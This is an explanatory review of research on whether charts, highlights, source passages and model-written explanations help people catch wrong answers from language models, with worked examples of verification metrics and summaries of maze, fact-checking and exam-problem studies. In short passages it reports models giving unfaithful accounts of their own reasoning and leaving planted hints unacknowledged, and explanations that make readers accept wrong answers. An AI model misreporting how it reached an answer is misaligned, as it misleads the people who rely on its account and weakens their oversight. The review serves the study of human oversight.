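# Do linked charts and diagrams help people check what a language model says?

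## What checking a model's answer involves and how studies measure it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text to write text of their own. They answer questions fluently and often add a reason for the answer. Right and wrong answers read much the same, so a person checking one has to look at something else, such as the figures or the document it concerns. Designers have tried to make this easier by putting a chart, a diagram or a marked-up image next to the model's words, and sometimes by linking particular words to particular parts of the picture. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, test whether such displays help. Much of their method comes from older work on explainable AI (XAI), which dealt mainly with systems that give a label or a score and some explanation of it.

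### Three things a reader might check

Suppose a manager asks a model how a chain of shops did this year. The model writes that sales fell by 12% in spring because cold weather kept customers away from the northern shops. A bar chart next to the sentence shows sales by quarter, and the chart is drawn from a table with a row for each region. Total sales were £5.0 million in winter and £4.4 million in spring. Northern sales fell from £2.0 million to £1.3 million, while sales everywhere else rose from £3.0 million to £3.1 million.

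The manager can use two bars of the chart to check whether the answer is true, since a drop of £0.6 million from £5.0 million is 12%. Checking whether the explanation follows from the data takes longer. The regional rows show that the whole fall was in the north, but the table has no data on the weather, so it supports only part of the explanation. The manager might also wonder how the model reached its answer, but neither the chart nor the table can show whether it added up the rows or copied the 12% from a memo that someone pasted into the conversation.

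A *generated explanation* is text that a model writes to say why its answer is right or how it reached it. It does not necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer, and neither does a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation must name every factor that causally affected the output and correctly describe how those factors relate. They give an example from earlier research on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, its internal computation relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". Asked how it had found the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Anyone can check that the sum is 95, but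 researchers needed special tools for tracing the model's internals to find that the description was incomplete.

Other evidence comes from tests in which researchers add a suggested answer to the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though Barez and colleagues report a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in 2020, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses their term "plausible" for an explanation that satisfies people.

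User studies of linked displays mostly test whether people can tell if the answer is true. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define verification as working out whether a candidate answer is correct, and argue that for a single decision it matters more than an explanation's faithfulness to how the model worked. In their view, a rationale that a system made up afterwards can still help if the reader can check it. A *saliency map* is a heat map over an image that marks the regions that most influenced a model's prediction. Such maps concern how the model worked, but Fok and Weld say they rarely let anyone confirm the answer.

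They also describe two ways a reader can go wrong by judging an answer by its explanation. The system may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, for example if the northern shops really had struggled but the total had risen. Or the answer may be right and the explanation wrong, in which case a manager who knows that the spring was warm might reject the correct 12% because the explanation blamed the weather.

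### How designers join text and picture

A *visual summary* is a chart, diagram, heat map or marked-up image that shows the data, evidence or steps behind an answer. The simplest arrangement is a *side-by-side display*, which puts the text and picture on screen together without connecting their parts. A manager who reads "12% in spring" has to find the right bars without help. A *link* lets the reader trace a piece of generated text to the chart part, data cell or passage it is based on, by matching colours, hovering or clicking.

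*The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 98 publications on text that accompanies charts. In 57, text and chart are equally important and usually next to each other; 41 put short texts such as labels inside the chart, and 12 put small charts inside running text. Some publications do more than one of these. The usual argument for doing more than placing text and chart close together is the split-attention effect, a finding from educational psychology that learners spend effort when they have to combine separate sources in their heads. One eye-tracking study in the survey found that people did not integrate text and chart well even when they saw both at once.

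Most designers link a phrase to a chart by fading everything except the part the phrase describes when the reader points at it. Giving the phrase and its bar the same colour is also common, and at least one system draws a line between them. In some tools, editing a sentence also changes the chart, and filtering the chart rewrites the sentence.

Any of these can lead the manager from "12% in spring" to the two bars, but none of them shows that the bars are right. If the model drew the chart itself and left out a region, the chart and the sentence will agree and both will be wrong. A link to the cells of the source table helps because the reader can find the omitted rows there. Readers can also make their own chart, choosing which rows to plot and how to group them. They then don't have to rely on the model's choice of evidence, but this takes time and some skill with charts.

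Lan and colleagues sort the purposes of text around charts into five tasks: explain, emphasise, couple (which includes links), adapt and verify. The verify task covers ways for readers to assess and challenge a text, and the survey lists few tools for it. Some let people edit a faulty description, and a few let them accept or reject a sentence that a model wrote. Lan and colleagues call the task "a critical yet almost entirely unexplored frontier". Experiments are needed to test whether readers who can reject a sentence reject the right ones.

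### Counting right and wrong judgements

In the basic experiment, participants see a series of model outputs, and the researchers know which are wrong, often because they planted the errors. Participants accept or reject each one. Several measures come out of this:

- *verification accuracy*: the share of outputs, right and wrong together, that a person judges correctly;
- *error detection rate*: the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects;
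- *acceptance rate*: the share of all outputs that a person accepts as right;
- *over-reliance*: accepting an output that is wrong. Its opposite, rejecting a right one, is under-reliance.

Most experimenters also record the time per item. Time means little alone, since the fastest participant is the one who accepts everything unread.

Verification accuracy can hide what matters most, which is how often readers accept wrong answers. In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are right and 30 are wrong. With display A, readers accept 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. With display B, they accept 80% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. The fractions in the table are averages over many readers.

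| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 66.5 | 56 |
| Right answers rejected | 3.5 | 14 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 21 | 10.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 9 | 19.5 |
| Verification accuracy | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Error detection rate | 30% | 65% |
| Acceptance rate | 87.5% | 66.5% |

Readers score 75.5% with either display, but they make different mistakes. With display A they accept 21 wrong answers. With display B they accept only 10.5, but they also reject 10.5 more right answers than readers with A do. Which display is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. B would be better for checking drug doses, while A would probably be better for film recommendations. A person who accepted all 100 answers without looking would score 70%, so 75.5% is a modest improvement.

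There is a further question about what display B has done to its readers. They may have become better at telling right from wrong, or merely more suspicious. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach the detection of wrong outputs through signal detection theory, which separates these two. Its measure of the ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected),

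where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For display A this gives z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12, and for display B z(0.65) − z(0.20) = 0.39 + 0.84 = 1.23. The values are close. Most of the gain in error detection comes from a greater readiness to reject, and a plain warning that the model makes mistakes might have achieved much of it without any chart.

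Accepting a model's answer does not show that the display had any effect, since a manager who already believed that sales had fallen would agree with the model anyway. Many experimenters therefore ask for the participant's own answer first, then show the model's and allow a change of mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Researchers can then count how often people drop a wrong answer of their own for the model's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the model is wrong. But the procedure is best suited to tasks that people can attempt unaided, and it turns checking into a comparison with an answer they have already given.

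Long answers fit the scheme badly. Within one sentence, the manager may accept the 12% and the part about the north but reject the part about the weather. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people rely on some parts of a model's text and doubt others, so a single accept-or-reject verdict misses much of what happens. They suggest also tracking what people do to verify an answer, such as clicking through to a source. Most experiments avoid the difficulty by using short outputs with one clear verdict, which makes the results easier to count but the task less like ordinary use.

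Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcome. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the system is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the system's answer is sensible, and it seems odd to call it over-reliance on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the person deferred to whichever of the two was more likely to be right. Their objection is strongest when the reader cannot check the answer. When the evidence against a wrong answer is on the screen, the number of wrong answers that readers accept is a fair test of whether the display helped them use that evidence.

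### Why ratings of trust cannot stand in for the counts

Many studies also ask participants how far they trust the system or how helpful they found it, but these questions don't measure checking itself. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) draws on earlier work on automation to distinguish trust, an attitude usually measured by questionnaire, from reliance, which is behaviour that researchers can observe. Either can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis note that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and may rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative.

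*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how often the system is right, so a high trust rating is not good in itself. An average of 6 out of 7 may suit a model that is nearly always right, but for one that is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 it would suggest *over-trust*, the attitude that goes with over-reliance. To measure calibration, a researcher has to vary the system's accuracy and check whether trust changes with it.

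Ratings can also favour a display that is worse for catching errors. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants trusted and preferred explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but they caught more of its errors when the explanation was a set of photographs of similar meals. Ratings are still useful for predicting whether people will use a tool.

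### Why the share of wrong answers matters

Displays A and B tie only because 70 of the 100 answers are right. If 50 were right and readers behaved the same way, verification accuracy would be 62.5% for A and 72.5% for B. If 90 were right, it would be 88.5% for A and 78.5% for B. The ranking reverses even though the error detection rates stay at 30% for A and 65% for B, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how many items were wrong.

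The habits also change in practice, because people tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that breast-screening readers found some cancers when half the cases had cancer but missed the same ones when only 1% did.

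People also seem to miss an AI system's errors more often when those errors are rare. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), participants looked for a letter T among L-like shapes while a mock AI drew a box around the shape it had supposedly identified as the T. When the AI was right half the time, participants caught nearly all the boxes around a wrong letter, an error that takes only a glance to check. When it was right 95% of the time, participants caught significantly fewer. The evidence is not strong, because each person in the 95% group saw just two such errors and a follow-up experiment found only a non-significant trend in the same direction.

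Those two errors per person also show why experimenters plant so many. At a realistic error rate, a session of 20 answers might contain one wrong one, too few to measure anyone's detection rate. So experimenters make a third or a half of the answers wrong, and participants may become more watchful than they would be at work. Nobody in these three studies was reading a model's prose, and the effect may be weaker or stronger for people who are. Still, a detection rate measured when half the answers are wrong probably overstates how well the same readers would do with a model that errs once in twenty answers.

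## Maze experiments on pictured and written explanations

People may accept a wrong answer because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes, in five studies with a total of 731 people recruited online in the United States. They prepared "the AI's" answers and explanations themselves, without a language model, so they could give everyone the same answer and change only how hard it was to check.

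### The task

Participants had to work out which of a maze's four exits the starting point led to. Easy mazes measured 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. The simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests.

Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path to it, either as *highlights* (a line on the maze from the start to the suggested exit) or as *written directions* (a list of moves beside the maze, such as "left, up, right, up"). The path was right whenever the suggestion was right, and it went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

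Participants were told whether they were right after each practice maze, but got no feedback in the main phase. People with easy and medium mazes answered 30 questions, six of them with wrong suggestions, and people with hard mazes answered half as many questions. Over-reliance was the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepted, or 100% minus the error detection rate. Someone who picked exits at random would match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time.

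### Weighing effort against reward

Vasconcelos and colleagues draw on the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh a strategy's effort against its likely benefit, often unconsciously. A participant given a suggestion and an explanation can accept the suggestion unchecked, solve the maze alone, or check the explanation.

They describe this choice in words, but a simple version fits into three formulas. Let R be the value of a right answer, p the chance that the suggestion is right, s the effort of solving the maze and c the effort of checking the explanation, all in the same units. Assume that people who solve or check make no mistakes, and that anyone who finds an error then solves the maze. The expected payoffs are:

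- accept unchecked: pR
- solve alone: R − s
- check the explanation: R − c − (1 − p)s

Checking is better than accepting the answer when c is less than (1 − p)(R − s), and better than solving the maze alone when c is less than ps. If c exceeds either limit, people will not read the explanation.

Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, solving a hard maze takes 40 points of effort, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Following a highlighted line takes 5 points of effort, and matching written directions to the maze takes 35.

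| Invented case | Accept | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, highlights | 80 | 60 | 87 |
| Hard maze, written directions | 80 | 60 | 57 |
| Hard maze, written directions, right answer worth 300 | 240 | 260 | 257 |
| Easy maze (2 points to solve), highlights (2 points to check) | 80 | 98 | 97.6 |
| Hard maze, highlights, AI right 95% of the time | 95 | 60 | 93 |

The best choice is to check the AI's answer when it comes with highlights and to accept it when it comes with written directions. With a larger reward, accepting is a poor choice even if the explanation doesn't help. Highlights hardly matter on an easy maze, because people do well to solve it themselves. The last row goes beyond the experiments, nearly all of which used an AI that was right 80% of the time. If the AI seldom errs, even an easy check is no longer worthwhile, which may be one reason people miss rare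 errors.

### Harder mazes

In Study 1, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion and half also saw highlights. The published estimates are differences in log-odds. The log-odds of accepting a wrong suggestion are the natural logarithm of the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it. The appendix to an earlier workshop paper, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), contains enough of the statistical model to convert some estimates into approximate percentages for a typical person and maze.

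| Wrong suggestions accepted | Suggestion only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mazes | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Medium mazes | 20% | 9% |
| Hard mazes | 67% | 27% |

Only the difference on hard mazes is clear (1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76). Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a reduction on medium mazes. They did not confirm it, but the interval (−0.31 to 2.08) includes a sizeable reduction. They count the easy mazes as support for their account, because highlights save little effort on a maze that anyone can solve. This is weak evidence, because participants accepted almost no wrong suggestions on easy mazes even without help, which left little for highlights to reduce.

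In an unplanned analysis, highlights also raised overall accuracy on hard mazes, so people were not just rejecting both correct and incorrect suggestions more often.

### Highlights against written directions

For Study 2, the researchers recruited another 170 people, gave them all written directions, and compared them with the 170 people who had seen highlights in Study 1. Over-reliance was lower among people who saw highlights than among those who read directions, both for medium mazes (−1.63, interval −2.78 to −0.56) and for hard mazes (−1.63, interval −2.57 to −0.69).

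A difference of 1.63 in log-odds means that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with written directions as with highlights. The intervals run from about 2 to 16 times on medium mazes and 2 to 13 times on hard ones. If people with highlights accepted 27% of wrong suggestions on hard mazes, as in Study 1, then people with written directions accepted about 65%, with an interval of 43% to 83%.

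The model in the workshop appendix estimates that, on what are probably the medium mazes, people accepted about 3% of wrong suggestions with highlights and 15% with written directions. The odds ratio is much the same as on hard mazes, but the gap is 12 percentage points instead of 38 because people accepted few wrong suggestions overall. These percentages are rough. The Study 1 model gives 9% for highlights on medium mazes, and the Study 2 model gives 3%.

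Written directions did no better than the suggestion alone at any maze size. They also did no detectable harm, although other researchers have suspected that the mere presence of an explanation makes people more trusting.

Study 2's comparison of highlights with written directions has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited the second group later instead of assigning people to the two formats at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The formats also differed in layout. The highlights lay on the maze itself, while the written directions stood next to it with no links between them, so readers had to keep their place in a long list of moves and in the maze at once. Lighting up each square as the reader pointed at a word might have removed much of that work, and so might a better sentence, such as "the path crosses a wall just after the third turn". Study 2 is good evidence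 that people don't use explanations that are laborious to check, but weak evidence on whether pictures are better than words in general.

### More obvious errors and larger rewards

Study 3 was a small exploratory study on hard mazes. Sixteen people saw a highlighted line that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that changed colour after the wall. Nobody who saw the colour change accepted a wrong suggestion. Stopping the line was not clearly better than drawing it in full.

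However, the colour change also pointed out the error, as well as making the path easier to follow. The software had to find where the path broke the rules before it could draw the change. Software can't test most claims in a language model's answer this way, but where it can, for instance by recalculating a percentage from a table, a warning may be more useful than an explanation.

Study 4 varied the reward by offering each of 114 people a bonus of 1 cent per right answer on hard mazes in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high with the small bonus as with the large one (a difference of 0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46). Highlights also reduced over-reliance, by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), which replicated the main result of Study 1 with new participants.

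Study 5 measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They chose repeatedly between working with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and working with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer for working with an explanation went down when they took it and up when they refused, until it settled near the point where they had no preference. By the workshop paper's estimates, people gave up about 25 credits for highlights and 7 for written directions. They gave up more for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones.

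This last study helps because the account is otherwise hard to disprove. If an explanation fails to reduce over-reliance, one can say that it was too much work to check, and the main measures in these experiments did not include effort or time. The prices at least show that people who saw both kinds of explanation found highlights more useful. But we can't tell from these studies how much faster anyone checked a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues also collected trust ratings but did not analyse whether explanations changed them, so the results cover only whether people caught errors.

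### How far the result reaches

Anyone can see when a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall. Fok and Weld call the maze "unusual" and compare it with a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to confirm. They listed 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies and judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five, including the maze. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

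Even a maze path can verify only some answers. If the path crosses a wall, that route fails, but another route might lead to the same exit. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze where people must decide which of three exits is nearest. A path to one exit would help little, and they expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Claims about data often require similar comparisons. If a model writes that the northern shops did worst, a reader can't confirm this from a highlighted bar for the north unless the chart also shows the other regions.

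The experimenters also drew every maze correctly and made sure that every wrong path contained a visible error. A language model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no visible flaw, or draw a chart that leaves out the rows that would expose the error. *Justified or Just Convincing?*, a 2026 study of whether a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, concludes that making errors easier to detect requires bringing in outside information suited to the subject. The maze experiments did not need outside information because all the information was already on the screen.

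Although a heat map on a chest X-ray looks more like the maze highlights, marking a patch of lung doesn't confirm a diagnosis the way an unbroken path confirms an exit. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos says developers have few kinds of explanation that people can check with much less work than doing the task by hand, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

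### Later tests and challenges

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, with suggestions from an AI that was right about 74% of the time. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI. The highlights reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as the decisions got harder and disappeared for the hardest. The evidence is modest, since this pattern was statistically significant for agreement with wrong suggestions (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy on the same biographies (p = 0.118).

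"Hard" means different things in the two experiments. A hard maze takes longer to search, but it has one clear solution, and a bad path through it is still visibly bad. Zhang and colleagues called a biography hard when people working without the AI disagreed about the answer. Highlighted words can't settle such a case because they show what influenced the AI, not which profession is correct. Both results therefore fit the view that explanations help when readers can use them to recognise an error. Many questions people bring to language models are hard in Zhang and colleagues' sense, and the maze result is a poor guide to those.

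Some support comes from outside mazes. In one of two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with suggestions from an AI. They over-relied on the AI least when they saw full explanations, and less with partial explanations than with none. Still, a fluent reader can often judge a grammar correction by rereading the sentence, so this task is closer to the maze task than to checking a claim about why sales fell.

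A direct replication with random assignment would settle the doubt about Study 2. In *WebXAII*, Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers rarely share the software they build for experiments on AI explanations, which makes replication harder. They offer an open-source tool for setting up such experiments.

The maze results may also not apply where people influence one another, since the participants all worked alone and people in an office usually don't. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes simulations in which users copy those around them. Making checking easier did not by itself reduce the harm from over-reliance, because the social pressure to accept answers remained. Showing users that others had checked worked much better. These simulations are not evidence of how real users behave.

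Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to testing how people check written answers in two earlier studies. Participants answered questions about a Wikipedia passage, which was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the passage. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants. They suspect that even five paragraphs were too easy to search. Among people given the long passages without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other said they skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The researchers' explanation fits the cost-benefit account, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. A fairer test would use documents too long to skim.

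## Written explanations compared with source passages

To check an answer against a document, a reader has to find the few sentences relevant to it. Software can retrieve those sentences, or a model can write an explanation for the reader to use instead of the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared the two approaches in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They included no charts or diagrams, so their results are a baseline for how well text alone helps readers check answers.

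### Fifteen answers about threatened animals

Researchers and lawyers now use language models to fill in tables from sets of documents, and the task was a small version of this work. Irons and colleagues used three news articles about saving threatened animals, including the capercaillie, a large grouse. The model GPT-OSS-20B filled in five fields for each article: the study's location, its digital technology, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

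All 15 of the model's answers were right, so the researchers also had it write a plausible wrong answer for each field. One article reported that feeding predators cut predation on capercaillie nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong, or four or five out of 15.

The researchers recruited 162 people online and randomly assigned 54 to each of three groups. The first group had the full article as a searchable PDF. The second had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, chosen by a standard search formula. The third had an explanation from the same model. Only the first group could open the article.

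| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Verification accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. A designer who considered only speed and accuracy would probably choose explanations, because people worked fastest with them and the differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08).

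### How many errors each group caught

The last two rows of the table are calculations from the published averages, not figures from the paper. Let h be the share of right answers that people accept and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. With 70% of the answers right:

- accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − f)
- acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3f

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 − 0.6f, so

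f = 0.5 − (accuracy − acceptance)/0.6.

For the explanation group, f = 0.5 − (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6 = 0.595, so they accepted about 60% of the wrong answers and caught about 40%. By the same calculation, people caught 74% of the wrong answers with the full article and 81% with passages. All three detection rates are approximate because the share of wrong answers was 30% only on average.

Irons and colleagues also compared the groups directly on the wrong answers, and the groups ranked in the same order as in their chart. The explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.78 below the passage group. If the gaps were 33 and 40 percentage points, as calculated, the standard deviation of individual scores would be roughly 23 to 28 points, which is plausible when each person saw only four or five wrong answers.

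Explanations changed how readily people accepted an answer but hardly changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones, at least by d′, a measure from signal detection theory. The calculated rates give a d′ of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations. These values are rough, especially for explanations, because small differences in the acceptance rate change d′ a lot when people accept nearly every right answer.

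The prompt told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not the answer was right. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or incorrect. It was therefore fairly reasonable for them to believe the explanation, and a model told to look for mistakes might have helped them more.

Sometimes the model went against its instructions and explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. Someone who simply followed the explanations would accept every right answer and reject only the wrong ones that the model had identified as wrong. A group of such people could easily produce rates like 98% and 40%, so even the 40% may reflect little checking by the readers themselves.

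People with explanations also trusted the AI's answers more, even though their answers were no more accurate than the other two groups'. They did not trust the explanations themselves more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, in which people miss more errors when a machine recommends a decision than when it only gathers information.

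People who used passages also rejected more of the right answers, about 16% compared with 9% for people with the full article. A three-paragraph passage may not contain everything needed to confirm an answer, and Irons and colleagues suspect that people preferred to reject what they could not confirm.

### Short facts and longer summaries

The differences came mostly from the longer answers. Accuracy was similar whatever support people had for the location and the technology, which take only a word or a phrase. People can quickly check an answer that short, such as whether a study took place in Scotland or Alberta.

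The other three fields called for a list or a summary, so a reader had to check each part. For example, the wrong answer about recommended actions combined the true proposal to feed predators in the Cairngorms with limits on hunting and a public campaign, which were false additions. On these fields, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. People with the full article were also more accurate than people with passages, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

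The gap in acceptance was also much wider for these fields. This fits the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments, but the analysis was exploratory. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the table, and professional data curators might read more critically.

### Explanations with the source within reach

The CSIRO participants who saw explanations could not check what those explanations were based on. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what happens when people can. They gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and responses from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Each person saw every combination of these conditions with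 right and wrong answers once.

| Theta's response | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |

People spotted few of the wrong answers in any condition because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, but the comparisons between conditions are still informative. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* also reports this pattern from several earlier studies. Sources helped people judge both right and wrong answers, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement in spotting wrong ones.

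Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When they had an explanation but no sources, their ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, averaging 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers when the explanation's details contradicted its conclusion, and 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions. The conclusion of one was that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and with only three such questions, the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves.

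Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When people did click, they still accepted most of the wrong answers, but they caught 37.0% of them, compared with 24.2% when they had sources and didn't click. This doesn't show that clicking caused the difference, since careful people may click more.

One remedy is to put the evidence on the same screen. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong, and could open two evidence documents with a click in the same window. About two thirds opened both documents for every claim. Explanations did not significantly increase reliance on wrong verdicts:

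- with no explanation, people used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts;
- with an explanation of the verdict, they used 39.5%;
- with an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, they used 32.1%.

People with an explanation opened all the evidence less often, 57% or 55% of the time depending on the type of explanation, compared with 83% for people without one. The result is encouraging, but a study with groups of about 70 could miss a few points of extra over-reliance. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, so someone who declined a wrong verdict had not necessarily found the error.

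An older, smaller experiment was less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) split 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than today's, wrote the explanations and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

| Share of claims judged correctly | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
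|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the model was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. They did better with passages than with the explanation, but passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for an explanation. Using both took slightly longer than using passages alone and had no clear benefit, even though the explanation cited the passages. With so few people per group, the drop from 54% to 43% is only suggestive.

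### Reasoning that readers cannot check

Sometimes readers have no source passage to consult, or lack the knowledge to use one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) set out to create that situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

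The participants had no source document or reference solution, only the problem, the answer and any text that came with it. The study design assumed that they used no outside tools. A derivation contains some of its own evidence, because an expert can test whether each line follows from the one before. The researchers chose participants who mostly could not do this, although they acknowledge that some may have been able to solve some of the problems.

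Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, another also saw R1's full chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of it instead. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote after R1 had answered. One group got one-sided explanations, which gave reasons why the answer was right, and the other got *dual explanations*, which also gave reasons why it might be wrong.

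| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Full chain of thought | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Summary | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Dual explanation | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only dual explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. A full chain of thought did help to some extent, since people accepted more right answers and over-reliance did not change. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either a full chain of thought or a dual explanation, and d′ was about the same (0.57 and 0.54, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone). Summaries also improved on the answer alone for both right and wrong answers, though by less than dual explanations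 did.

The samples were also small, with only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points. Dual explanations beat the answer alone by 7 points and beat one-sided explanations by 11. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance.

An explanation that people find helpful does not necessarily help them judge answers correctly. People said that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, more often than for any other format, even though a separate model had written those explanations after the answer was produced. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

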